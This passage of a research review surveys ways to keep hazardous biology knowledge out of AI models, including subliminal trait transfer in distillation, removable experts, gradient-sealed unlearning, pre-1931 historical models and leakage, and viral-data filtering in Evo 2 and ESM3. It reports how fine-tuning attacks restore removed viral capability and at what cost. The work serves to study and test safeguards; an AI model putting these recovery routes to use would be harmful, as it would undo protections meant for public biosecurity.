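*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found weak transfer between models that shared neither starting weights nor training data, and even between different architectures. They counted how many students preferred the target animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, and the median gain in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points, although one student gained 61. A shared base model therefore makes transfer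 much stronger but isn't necessary.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. It also usually disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when fine-tuning all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

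These results don't show that a student could learn virology from lists of numbers. The student already knows what an owl is, and the training only makes it more likely to name one. The signal is also crude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model, so the training passed on the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students' preferences for things similar to the teacher's favourite also rose, often by more than their preference for the favourite itself. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often it used each number,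 and this kept 40–92% of the transfer in their small Pythia models. Those frequencies contain too little information to convey a laboratory protocol.

Specific facts seem to transfer poorly from teacher to student, even in ordinary distillation. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counted 1,955 training examples that a teacher had memorised and a comparison model trained without a teacher had not. The student had memorised only 18 of them, or 0.9%. Broader knowledge may transfer better. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) found that students could learn about domains missing from their own training data, though they often lost this knowledge later.

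Skills that a student model already has in a weak form are a more realistic concern. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model learned to count letters in lists of words and then answered unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. If a developer trained its public model on answers from its unrestricted model, even harmless ones, the training might strengthen whatever dangerous knowledge the public model still had. None of these studies tested that.

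The relearning tests are better evidence about Lee and colleagues' method than any of the owl experiments. If the students had picked up much Korean by a hidden route, they would have relearned it quickly, and the best of them didn't. Random starting weights also remove the shared base that makes subliminal transfer strong. An UNDO student keeps part of that base, which is another reason to prefer a high α.

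### Moving knowledge into deletable experts

Jin and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory try to get something like GRAM's removable modules without repeating pretraining. Their method, REX, adds removable experts to an existing mixture-of-experts model.

REX first counts how often the router picks each expert on forget-domain text and on general text. In every layer, it copies the eight experts whose counts differ most and weakens the originals. Further training on forget-domain text changes only the copies and the router. Training on general text changes only the original experts and blocks the copies, so the model learns to work without them and the hazardous knowledge in the originals fades. Two extra loss terms train the router to send forget-domain tokens to the copies and keep other tokens away. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to suppress the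 remaining hazardous knowledge.

For later fine-tuning, the developer puts the copies back, trains the whole model, and deletes the copies again before release. The router keeps sending biology to the copies, so deleting them removes much of what the model relearns. These are the WMDP-Bio scores in per cent, where guessing gives 25%. The fine-tuning uses the same 250 million tokens without life sciences.

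| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| REX, copies kept | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 |
| REX, copies deleted | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, copies deleted after fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |
| RMU alone | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| RMU alone, after fine-tuning | 78.3 | 82.0 | 60.8 |

REX kept far more of its removal than RMU did after fine-tuning, but that result depends on having the copies to put back, and someone who downloads the public version doesn't have them. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the version without copies, its score rose to 63.0% on Qwen3.5, 64.6% on Intern-S2 and 55.7% on Gemma 4. One reason is that much of the knowledge never moved into the copies. Deleting them without the RMU step left scores of 63–70%, so a large part of the removal came from RMU's suppression, which fine-tuning reverses. The fine-tuning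 data also contained no biology, which an attacker would use.

Deletion also lowers a model's scores in other subjects, mostly neighbouring ones. The public version of Qwen3.5 scores 77.2% on MMLU, down from 82.4% for the original. Jin and colleagues say the change is less than 3 points, but they are comparing two versions of the REX model. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects account for 57–75% of the MMLU loss. The public version of Intern-S2 scores 68.2% in those subjects, compared with 85.8% for a version treated with the RMU step alone.

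### Sealing gradients

The other attempt from autumn 2026, *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues), aims to make a model learn a forbidden subject slowly during fine-tuning, even if it never knew the subject.

Their argument starts with a single step of fine-tuning. Let S be the model's score on the forbidden subject, η the size of the step and g the gradient of the attacker's training loss. For a small step, the score can rise by at most about

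η · L · ‖g_S‖

where g_S is the part of the gradient that points in directions affecting the subject, and L limits how steeply the score can change. Unlearning lowers S, but nothing in the usual methods makes g_S small. A model can therefore score badly and still be quick to teach.

To shrink g_S, the researchers use the gates in the feed-forward layers of Llama and Qwen models. Each gate computes a number u from its input and passes it through the SiLU function, u / (1 + e^(−u)). When u is far below zero, the function is almost flat, so small changes to the gate's weights hardly affect the output. The gradient for those weights is therefore close to zero, and fine-tuning barely changes them.

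The method, gradient-sealed unlearning, first fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model briefly on forbidden text to find the gates whose u rises most. It then trains the original model with a penalty of max(0, u − τ)² on those gates, which pushes u down to a negative threshold τ or lower. Other loss terms suppress answers about the subject and preserve everything else.

A preliminary experiment suggests that this can block only part of the learning. When the researchers froze the 10% of channels that had responded most in the throwaway copy, the model learned 24% less from fine-tuning, and the rest of the learning went through other channels. Sealing also flattened the chosen gates much less than the theory calls for, lowering their average slope by about a quarter in a 2-billion-parameter model.

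The first main test used TOFU, a set of questions about fictitious authors. Models learned about 180 authors, and the attacker then taught them about 20 more. With sealing, the highest score the attacker could reach on a one-billion-parameter Llama model without badly damaging it was 27.9%, compared with 50.1% with no defence and 30.5% with the best rival method. In Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model tested, sealing failed when the attacker and defender used different questions. After five rounds of training, the sealed model scored 92.9% and the undefended one 90.9%. Sealing held the score to 45.1% when both used the same questions, but a developer can't count on that.

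The second test was an attempt to restore WMDP knowledge to Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model that had it before unlearning. After 125 training steps on forget-domain text, the sealed model scored 34.1% on the biology questions and a model treated with RMU scored 34.8%, compared with 65.4% for the untreated model. The attack used only about 2,000 examples and a low learning rate, and scores also stayed at or below 40% with all eight other defences. Jin and colleagues' longer fine-tuning reversed the effect of RMU almost completely, so this attack was probably too weak to show whether sealing adds any protection.

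## Talkie: whether a model trained on text before 1931 can work out what came later

One objection to data filtering is that a capable model might work out the missing subject by itself. Models trained only on old text offer a way to test this without using dangerous material. If a model's training text ends in 1930, all later events and discoveries are withheld from it, and anyone can check its guesses against what happened. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest model of this kind they knew of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. Radford also co-wrote the study of token filtering.

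### Telling a modern model to forget

Telling an existing model to answer as if it were still 1930 would be much cheaper than training one on old text. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b. Every model had answered the factual and counterfactual questions below correctly without the instruction, so a failure meant that the model had used knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

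When told to ignore everything after a given date, GPT-4o succeeded on 64.7% of questions about facts that had changed since then. It did worse on counterfactual questions, where a later event matters but the question doesn't name it. For example, a model told to answer as of 2019 might be asked whether airlines will have a good 2020. Its answer may reflect knowledge of the pandemic without mentioning it. GPT-4o succeeded on 50.5% of the counterfactual questions, and on only 25.1% when the prompt also told it to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads the model to retrieve later facts. With their best prompt, which had GPT-4o restate its cutoff and recall some relevant dated facts before answering, it succeeded on 66.4% of the counterfactual questions.

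They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the pretended cutoff set up to nine years before the event. The right answer was always no, so a model that answered no every time would have scored 100%. With the best prompt, Llama scored 89.5% on average, revealing knowledge from after the cutoff about one time in ten.

An instruction like this cannot restrict access, because a user can write a different prompt. It is also a poor way to study inference, since any apparent foresight may be memory. Prompting has an advantage if the aim is only to sound like the past. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions about English-speaking life between 1831 and 1930, with nearly all the answers taken from texts of the time. Historical models were best at assigning high probability to the real answers, but commercial models wrote better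 answers of their own.

### Talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues also trained a model with the same design as talkie on 260 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. Talkie did about as well as that model on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

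The twins have the same size and training compute, so neither can explain the rest of the gap. Their training data can, but it differs in much more than date. Talkie's text covers different subjects, and software had to transcribe all of it from scanned pages. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Much of Talkie's shortfall may therefore come from transcription errors rather than from the missing 95 years of text.

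Talkie is also weak by today's standards. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it on HellaSwag, the test of plausible continuations that *Deep Ignorance* also used. Talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with an eighth as many parameters. Most historical models lose a few points on such tests because the wording is modern. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the questions in the prose of the 1800s, Talkie's score hardly changed, while two smaller historical models gained about four points and a modern model, Qwen3-4B, lost twelve.

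The objection is about very capable models, so a larger Talkie would be a better test. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level version in the summer of 2026, but in mid-September their page still listed it as a next step. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT.

### Later text in old collections

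A model's correct answer about later events counts as inference only if the answer wasn't in its training data. When someone asked Talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed several of his laws. The answer came from later text that had leaked into the training data past a filter that looked for words and phrases too modern for a document's supposed date.

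Leakage can happen when a library catalogue gives the wrong year, or when a modern editor has added an introduction and footnotes to an old book. The newest transcription software, which is built on language models, makes fewer mistakes than older software but sometimes inserts modern facts into the text it transcribes.

According to Levine and colleagues, an earlier 7-billion-parameter Talkie clearly had knowledge of Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter version's knowledge also included some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues don't report that both versions trained on the same text with the same filter, so the larger one's training text may have contained more about the war. The larger model may instead have learned more from the same few leaked documents, which would fit Rathi and Radford's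 worry about filters. Separating the two explanations would require training both sizes on identical data.

Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913, but it could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918. An early version had also learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both facts to the way libraries date periodicals. Their filter used the main date in each catalogue entry, which for a journal can be the year it began. The *Journal of the House of Representatives* began in 1789, so the filter treated volumes from long after 1913 as eighteenth-century text.

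Luo and colleagues measured leakage more systematically by asking several historical models about 1,744 events since 1700. Each question described an event, and the model had to add a correct fact that wasn't in the description. These are the percentages of events for which each model succeeded.

| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 13 billion | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
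| Talkie, before chat training | 13 billion | 1930 | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| TypewriterLM, chat version | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900, chat version | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The low figures in the last column are only partly reassuring, because a model that can barely answer questions about its own period will also answer few about a later one, even if its training data covered that period. Chat training tripled the number of later events that Talkie could discuss, most likely because it made the model better at answering questions in general. The quiz also covers only events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, could recall well, and it can't detect subtler leakage, such as the social attitudes of a later time.

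Leaked knowledge doesn't appear consistently in Talkie's answers either. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, asked whether a second world war was coming, answered that it was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Yet it gave details of the Second World War when asked differently. One wrong forecast is therefore poor evidence that a model wasn't trained on text about an event.

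### A cutoff that was off by two centuries

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had even more trouble with classical Chinese. The open collections of old Chinese books carry no publication dates, so Liu first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus was supposed to end in 1840, but it contained hardly anything from after 1644, apart from stray material from as late as the twentieth century.

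The model's output revealed the problem. When Liu prompted the model with the names of the Qing dynasty's reigns in order, up to the one current in 1840, its most probable continuation was the name of the next reign, which began in 1851.

Liu then had a language model date the books from their titles, catalogue entries and first lines, and deleted paragraphs that contained later reign names or modern scholars' names. A search of the cleaned text for those names found almost nothing, which only confirmed that the deletion had worked. A search for other signs of late text found prefaces from the 1840s, at least four books that were probably written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

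Liu trained a new model with 983 million parameters on this corpus and tried several tests on it, none of which would have revealed the remaining late text. Similarly, if a developer removes virology from a training set and then checks the result with the filter's own keyword list or a quiz, either check might miss any virology that remains.

### Modern habits from modern teachers

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers usually fix this by fine-tuning the model on example conversations, but for Talkie those conversations would have been modern. Levine and colleagues instead made their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter writing.

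These weren't enough, so they brought in modern models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Talkie's answers, and training favoured the answers it preferred. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of fine-tuning used conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues admit that this kind of training inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common in web journalism.

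Chat training also affected Talkie's performance on the knowledge and inference questions in *Chronologic*. The original Talkie gave the right answer the highest probability 44.0% of the time, and the chat version did so only 25.1% of the time. In Luo and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, chat training had greatly improved Talkie's results. The two tests measure different things. Luo and colleagues had the models write answers, while for these questions Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers worded in the style of the period. Chat training could make a model better at producing what it knows while moving its language away from that style.

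Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern language out of TypewriterLM's answers. Each answer in their fine-tuning data could use only words from a single passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. TypewriterLM followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, which had learned from answers written freely by modern models. But Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a modern model chose which examples to keep. The owl experiments also showed that a trait can pass through text that shows no sign of it, so checking the vocabulary may not catch every modern influence.

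### Surprise by decade

To test whether Talkie could anticipate later events, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured how surprising it found them. Surprise here is the loss on the text, expressed in bits:

surprise = −log₂(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the words. A description with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprise of 10 bits. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes makes long and short descriptions comparable.

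Surprise rose after 1930, most of all for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The gradual rise could reflect foresight, because a model that can infer something about the future should do better on 1935 than on 1965, but there are other possible explanations. The 1930s had many of the same politicians, companies and quarrels as the 1920s. Leaked text about Roosevelt and the war would also lower surprise for those years, and some of the later rise must come from words such as "television" and "astronaut" rather than from the events.

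If larger models were better at working out the future, their surprise at events after their cutoff should be closer to their surprise at events before it. Luo and colleagues' measurements don't show this pattern. Before chat training, Talkie's surprise was 1.41 times as high for events after its cutoff as for those before it. The ratio was 1.40 for GPT-1900, which is a quarter of Talkie's size, and 1.30 for TypewriterLM, which is between the two in size. The comparison is rough because the models' cutoffs and the events differ.

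Liu ran a better-controlled version of the test. The test text was a history of the Qing dynasty compiled between 1914 and 1927, and Liu divided each model's surprise by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model, on the same passages. This corrects for passages that are hard for any model. For Lüshi-1840, the result was 0.958 for events up to 1820 and 1.326 for events after 1840, and

1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38

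For four other modern models, the same ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01.

Liu then trained two smaller models, one on the same text as Lüshi-1840 and the other on that text plus only 2.7% more, mostly court records from the later reigns. The extra text cut the ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, removing about half of the excess over 1. The two models' results were close up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, where the added records begin. So the test mostly measured whether a model had been trained on the sources behind the history. A curve like Talkie's can show that a model is unfamiliar with later decades, but it is weak evidence of how much the model could work out.

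### Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues also gave historical models of several sizes a standard programming test in Python, a language first released in 1991. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model got 100 attempts at each problem, and its score is the share of problems it solved at least once.

This is a generous way to score. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

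1 − (1 − p)^100

so a model that gets a problem right once in a hundred tries has a 63% chance of passing it. Such a model is still useful to someone who can run all 100 programs and keep the one that works. It would be much less useful for laboratory protocols, where every attempt takes materials and time.

The historical models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, which included plenty of code. Every correct program the historical models wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. Talkie copied the function and changed a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understands inverse functions. Still, the historical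 models' scores rose slowly but steadily with training compute.

Nobody could deduce Python's notation from the books of 1930, because its designers chose it decades later. The models got the notation from the examples and supplied some arithmetic and the idea of undoing an operation themselves. The test is therefore better evidence about the other known weakness of filtering, that a user can paste the missing material into the prompt, than about whether models can infer a subject unaided. That weakness gets worse with scale, because larger historical models are better at using material they never trained on.

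### Physics after 1900

A scientific discovery would be stronger evidence. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether Talkie could arrive at the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, or in the patents for Sikorsky's helicopter and for xerography, the process behind photocopiers.

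Michael Hla built GPT-1900 with physics in mind. After the general training, he trained it on more physics texts, then on answering questions, and then with reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. The standard version's training data included some text from after 1900, according to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so Hla trained a second version to exclude it. The card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the starting point for the physics reasoning models, however, describes that model's extra physics texts as "pre-1905".

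In physics those few years make a large difference. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in December 1900, and in 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published the equations that Einstein reinterpreted a year later in his theory of special relativity. If the extra texts include either, a model that proposes quanta or relativity has much less to work out than a physicist of 1899 did. The model could also learn which ideas are right during reinforcement learning, if the training rewards answers for agreeing with modern physics.

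So an impressive answer from a historical model proves little until someone has ruled out leakage. The models tested so far are also so weak that their failures are little evidence of what stronger ones could do. In reply to one user, Talkie predicted that steamships would connect London and New York in ten days in 2026, though the fast liners of 1930 already crossed the Atlantic in under a week. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that Duvenaud told followers online that Talkie isn't yet smart enough to figure out its own cutoff date.

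### Facts, principles and hints

How worrying the objection is depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. Some facts do not follow from anything written earlier. At the end of 1930, Roosevelt had just won re-election as governor of New York, and an excellent forecaster might have given him a 10% chance of being president in 1936. The surprise at finding him president would then be log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, and better reasoning couldn't have reduced it to zero. But a mathematical theorem follows from axioms that people already accept, so anyone clever enough could in principle have proved Turing's result in 1930.

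Dangerous biology contains both kinds of knowledge. Researchers have to measure which mutation makes a particular virus spread more easily, and a model that has never seen the measurements can at best make an informed guess. But a capable model may be able to work out from general biology why an experiment failed and what to try next. Many skills are somewhere in between. For example, Marosi and Antal's chess models largely learned how to respond to check from games without any checks.

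A model can also recover a fact that no principle implies, if the remaining text contains enough hints. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the distances between various known cities and one that the training examples never named. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use that to answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or having the distances in its prompt. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

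Historical models differ most from filtered ones in the hints their training data contains. Apart from leaks, nothing in a historical model's training data was written by someone who knew about the Second World War. A filtered modern corpus is full of text by people who know the missing subject. They cite its papers, argue about its risks, and use its results when writing about neighbouring fields, so hints remain after the papers are removed. Even if a much larger Talkie failed to work out anything that came after 1930, a filtered model of the same ability might still piece together some of the virology its developers had removed.

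## Genome and protein models trained without viruses

Each record in a DNA or protein database is a string of letters, usually labeled with the organism it came from, so developers can exclude viruses from a model's training data by removing the records labeled as viral. Filtered text can still contain hints in passing remarks, but these databases have no such remarks. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3, removed viral records from the training data before releasing weights to the public.

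### Learning from sequences

DNA is a sequence of four kinds of chemical letters, called nucleotides. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a genome, just as a language model learns to predict the next word (*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*). The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed it with Nvidia and several universities. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that it was trained on 9 trillion letters. Proteins are made of 20 kinds of amino acids. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, learns by filling in hidden amino acids, and also uses information about a protein's shape and function.

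Sequences can teach a model some biology because evolution has already removed most of the versions that don't work. If a letter hardly ever varies between related organisms, changing it probably does harm. Researchers can therefore score a mutation with

score = log p(new letter) − log p(original letter)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to that letter at that position. They test the scores against laboratory measurements using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the same order as the laboratory did and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

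These models can also write new sequences. *Evo 2*, the Arc Institute's review of the model's first year, reports that 16 of 285 AI-designed bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria) worked in the laboratory. The worry is that a model equally skilled with human viruses could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

*Deep Ignorance* used thousands of keywords and a trained classifier to identify documents about biological threats. For sequences, the forget domain can be a list of organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) used six versions of such a list, drawn from a public classification of species. The narrowest contains only influenza A. Wider ones cover all viruses that infect humans, then all that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and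 plants), then all viruses. The widest adds proteins from other organisms that closely resemble viral proteins and might teach a model about them indirectly. Filtering out the human-infecting viruses removes 0.11% of the protein database, and the widest version removes 4.8%.

### What the developers left out

Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data but kept bacteriophages. They wanted to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design human viruses. The Arc Institute reports that the exclusion made the model worse at predicting human viruses, and that when testers had it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random".

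A later test, by six researchers of whom two had also worked on Evo 2, found much the same. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) measured Evo 2's perplexity, which is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely choices:

perplexity = 2^(loss in bits per letter)

Guessing at random among the four DNA letters gives a perplexity of 4, or 2 bits per letter. On human-infecting viruses, the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 had a median perplexity of about 3.8, or 1.94 bits, hardly better than guessing. Black and colleagues had shortened the stretch of DNA the model reads at once, which may have made its score slightly worse.

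Nobody outside the project can say how much of this is due to the exclusion, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. ESM3 does have such a baseline. In the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) describe ESM3-open, the public version with 1.4 billion parameters, and a counterpart trained with the same compute on unfiltered data. They removed 10.6 million sequences from ESM3-open's training data, consisting of sequences unique to viruses, sequences from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and close matches. They also deleted 14% of the keywords available for prompts, so that users could not request a viral or toxic function by name.

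The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but barely changed on other proteins, from 0.46 to 0.45. A simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature predicts the viral effects just as well, so Hayes and colleagues conclude that ESM3-open has essentially no information about how the tested viral families evolve. The model could still predict the shapes of viral proteins fairly well, scoring 0.56 compared with the twin's 0.60. Viral proteins fold according to the same chemistry as other proteins, which may be why the model could learn to predict their shapes from the proteins that remained.

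Excluding viruses from the training data has a downside for virologists, even when the model's other scores don't drop. Black and colleagues point out that a model that is bad at viruses is also less useful for designing vaccines, especially in an epidemic, when speed matters most.

### Larger models lose more

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested filtering more systematically. They trained protein models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, ESM3's predecessor. They did this at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viruses in the training data.

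Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, as it had for medicine and for GRAM's removed subjects. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196, while that of the filtered model, trained without viruses, rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model gained 99% as much as the unfiltered one. At 3 billion parameters, filtering also made the model worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch each other, but slightly better at predicting this for other proteins.

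The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the increase in loss at the largest size. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues were confident that filtering had made predictions about mutations worse. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by just 0.018. Filtering can only remove ability that a model would otherwise have had, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. ESM-2 is relatively weak on viruses, so a better design would probably have more ability to lose.

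Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. The gap was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it.

### How much comes back

Evo 2 and ESM3-open are open-weight models, and the sequences their developers removed are in public databases, so anyone with the skills can fine-tune the models on those sequences. Black and colleagues tried this with Evo 2 and withheld some details of their method for safety reasons.

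Fine-tuning only partly restored the ability. On 12 viral genomes held out of the fine-tuning data, median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Fine-tuning on bacteriophages alone lowered it to 3.73, and the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. The other test measured how well the model predicts which mutations help the virus that causes Covid escape antibodies. The score is the chance that the model ranks an escape mutation above a non-escape mutation, so guessing scores 0.5. The released model did no better than guessing, and the fine-tuned one scored 0.59. An existing tool built for the purpose scored 0.8, so someone with this goal would have had little reason to use Evo 2. Black and colleagues conclude that excluding data is unlikely to be a fully robust safeguard.

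*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a faster recovery. After less than one hour of fine-tuning on a single Nvidia H100 chip, Evo 2 predicted sequences from a withheld viral species as accurately as harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. The withheld species had close relatives in the fine-tuning data, which probably made this test easier than Black and colleagues'. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a plain-language account of the same work, adds that the model may have had some of the dangerous knowledge all along.

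Neither study could determine whether Evo 2 had recovered everything it would have learned without the filter. Maiwald and colleagues could check this for their own models, because they had matching models trained without the filter. Fine-tuning on the removed families restored the filtered models to the unfiltered models' average level at every size. The most expensive case was the largest model, which needed 12–20 hours on one H100, at a cost of $47–79. The researchers count only computing because most of the relevant protein data is public. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning made the model slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the viral gap that fine-tuning closed.

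The price of restoring a model rises with its size, from a few cents for the smallest models to about $15 at 650 million parameters. If it kept growing as it did between the two largest sizes, restoring a protein model with 40 billion parameters would cost between $300 and $1,600. That is a long extrapolation from two points, but even $1,600 would not stop a determined person.

Shorter fine-tuning may explain why the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after 300 million tokens, while the protein models recovered. The protein models took up to 1.4 billion tokens, or about 0.44% of their pretraining data, which is eight times the share that O'Brien and colleagues tried. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longest run in *Deep Ignorance* would cost only about $50, so neither study shows that filtering can withstand a well-funded attempt to restore the missing capability.

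Maiwald and colleagues recovered some of the ability without using viral data. Fine-tuning their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead by 0.091. A user might also supply the missing sequences in a prompt. The Arc Institute reports that Evo 2 can learn from examples in its prompt, as language models do, though that finding did not concern viruses.

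Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering suppresses the ability selectively but isn't a robust safeguard by itself. The Evo series is among only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*.

### Restricting the data instead

If anyone can download the missing data, a gap in a released model lasts only until someone trains the model on that data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026 by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, therefore proposes restricting access to some of the data. Its senior author is Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed a general call for such controls after a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions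 for early genetic engineering.

The companion paper *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which is most of biology | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a log of users |
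| BDL-2 | How viruses with the potential for animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or evade detection | Users with verified identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural strains | Advance screening, in a secure environment |

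In a secure environment, researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, which holds English health records, already works this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models they train there.

The rules would cover only newly created data. This is the proposal's largest limitation, because the recovery tests on Evo 2 and the ESM-2 models used viral sequences that are already public, so the rules would not preserve the gaps in those models. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the data that matters most does not exist yet. They expect experiments that link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour to be more useful for dangerous purposes than sequences alone, and such experiments are expensive. A 2025 report from the US National Academies supports this view.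 According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, a shortage of suitable data is one of the main things preventing current tools from designing dangerous viruses, and no known dataset could train a model to design an entirely new one.

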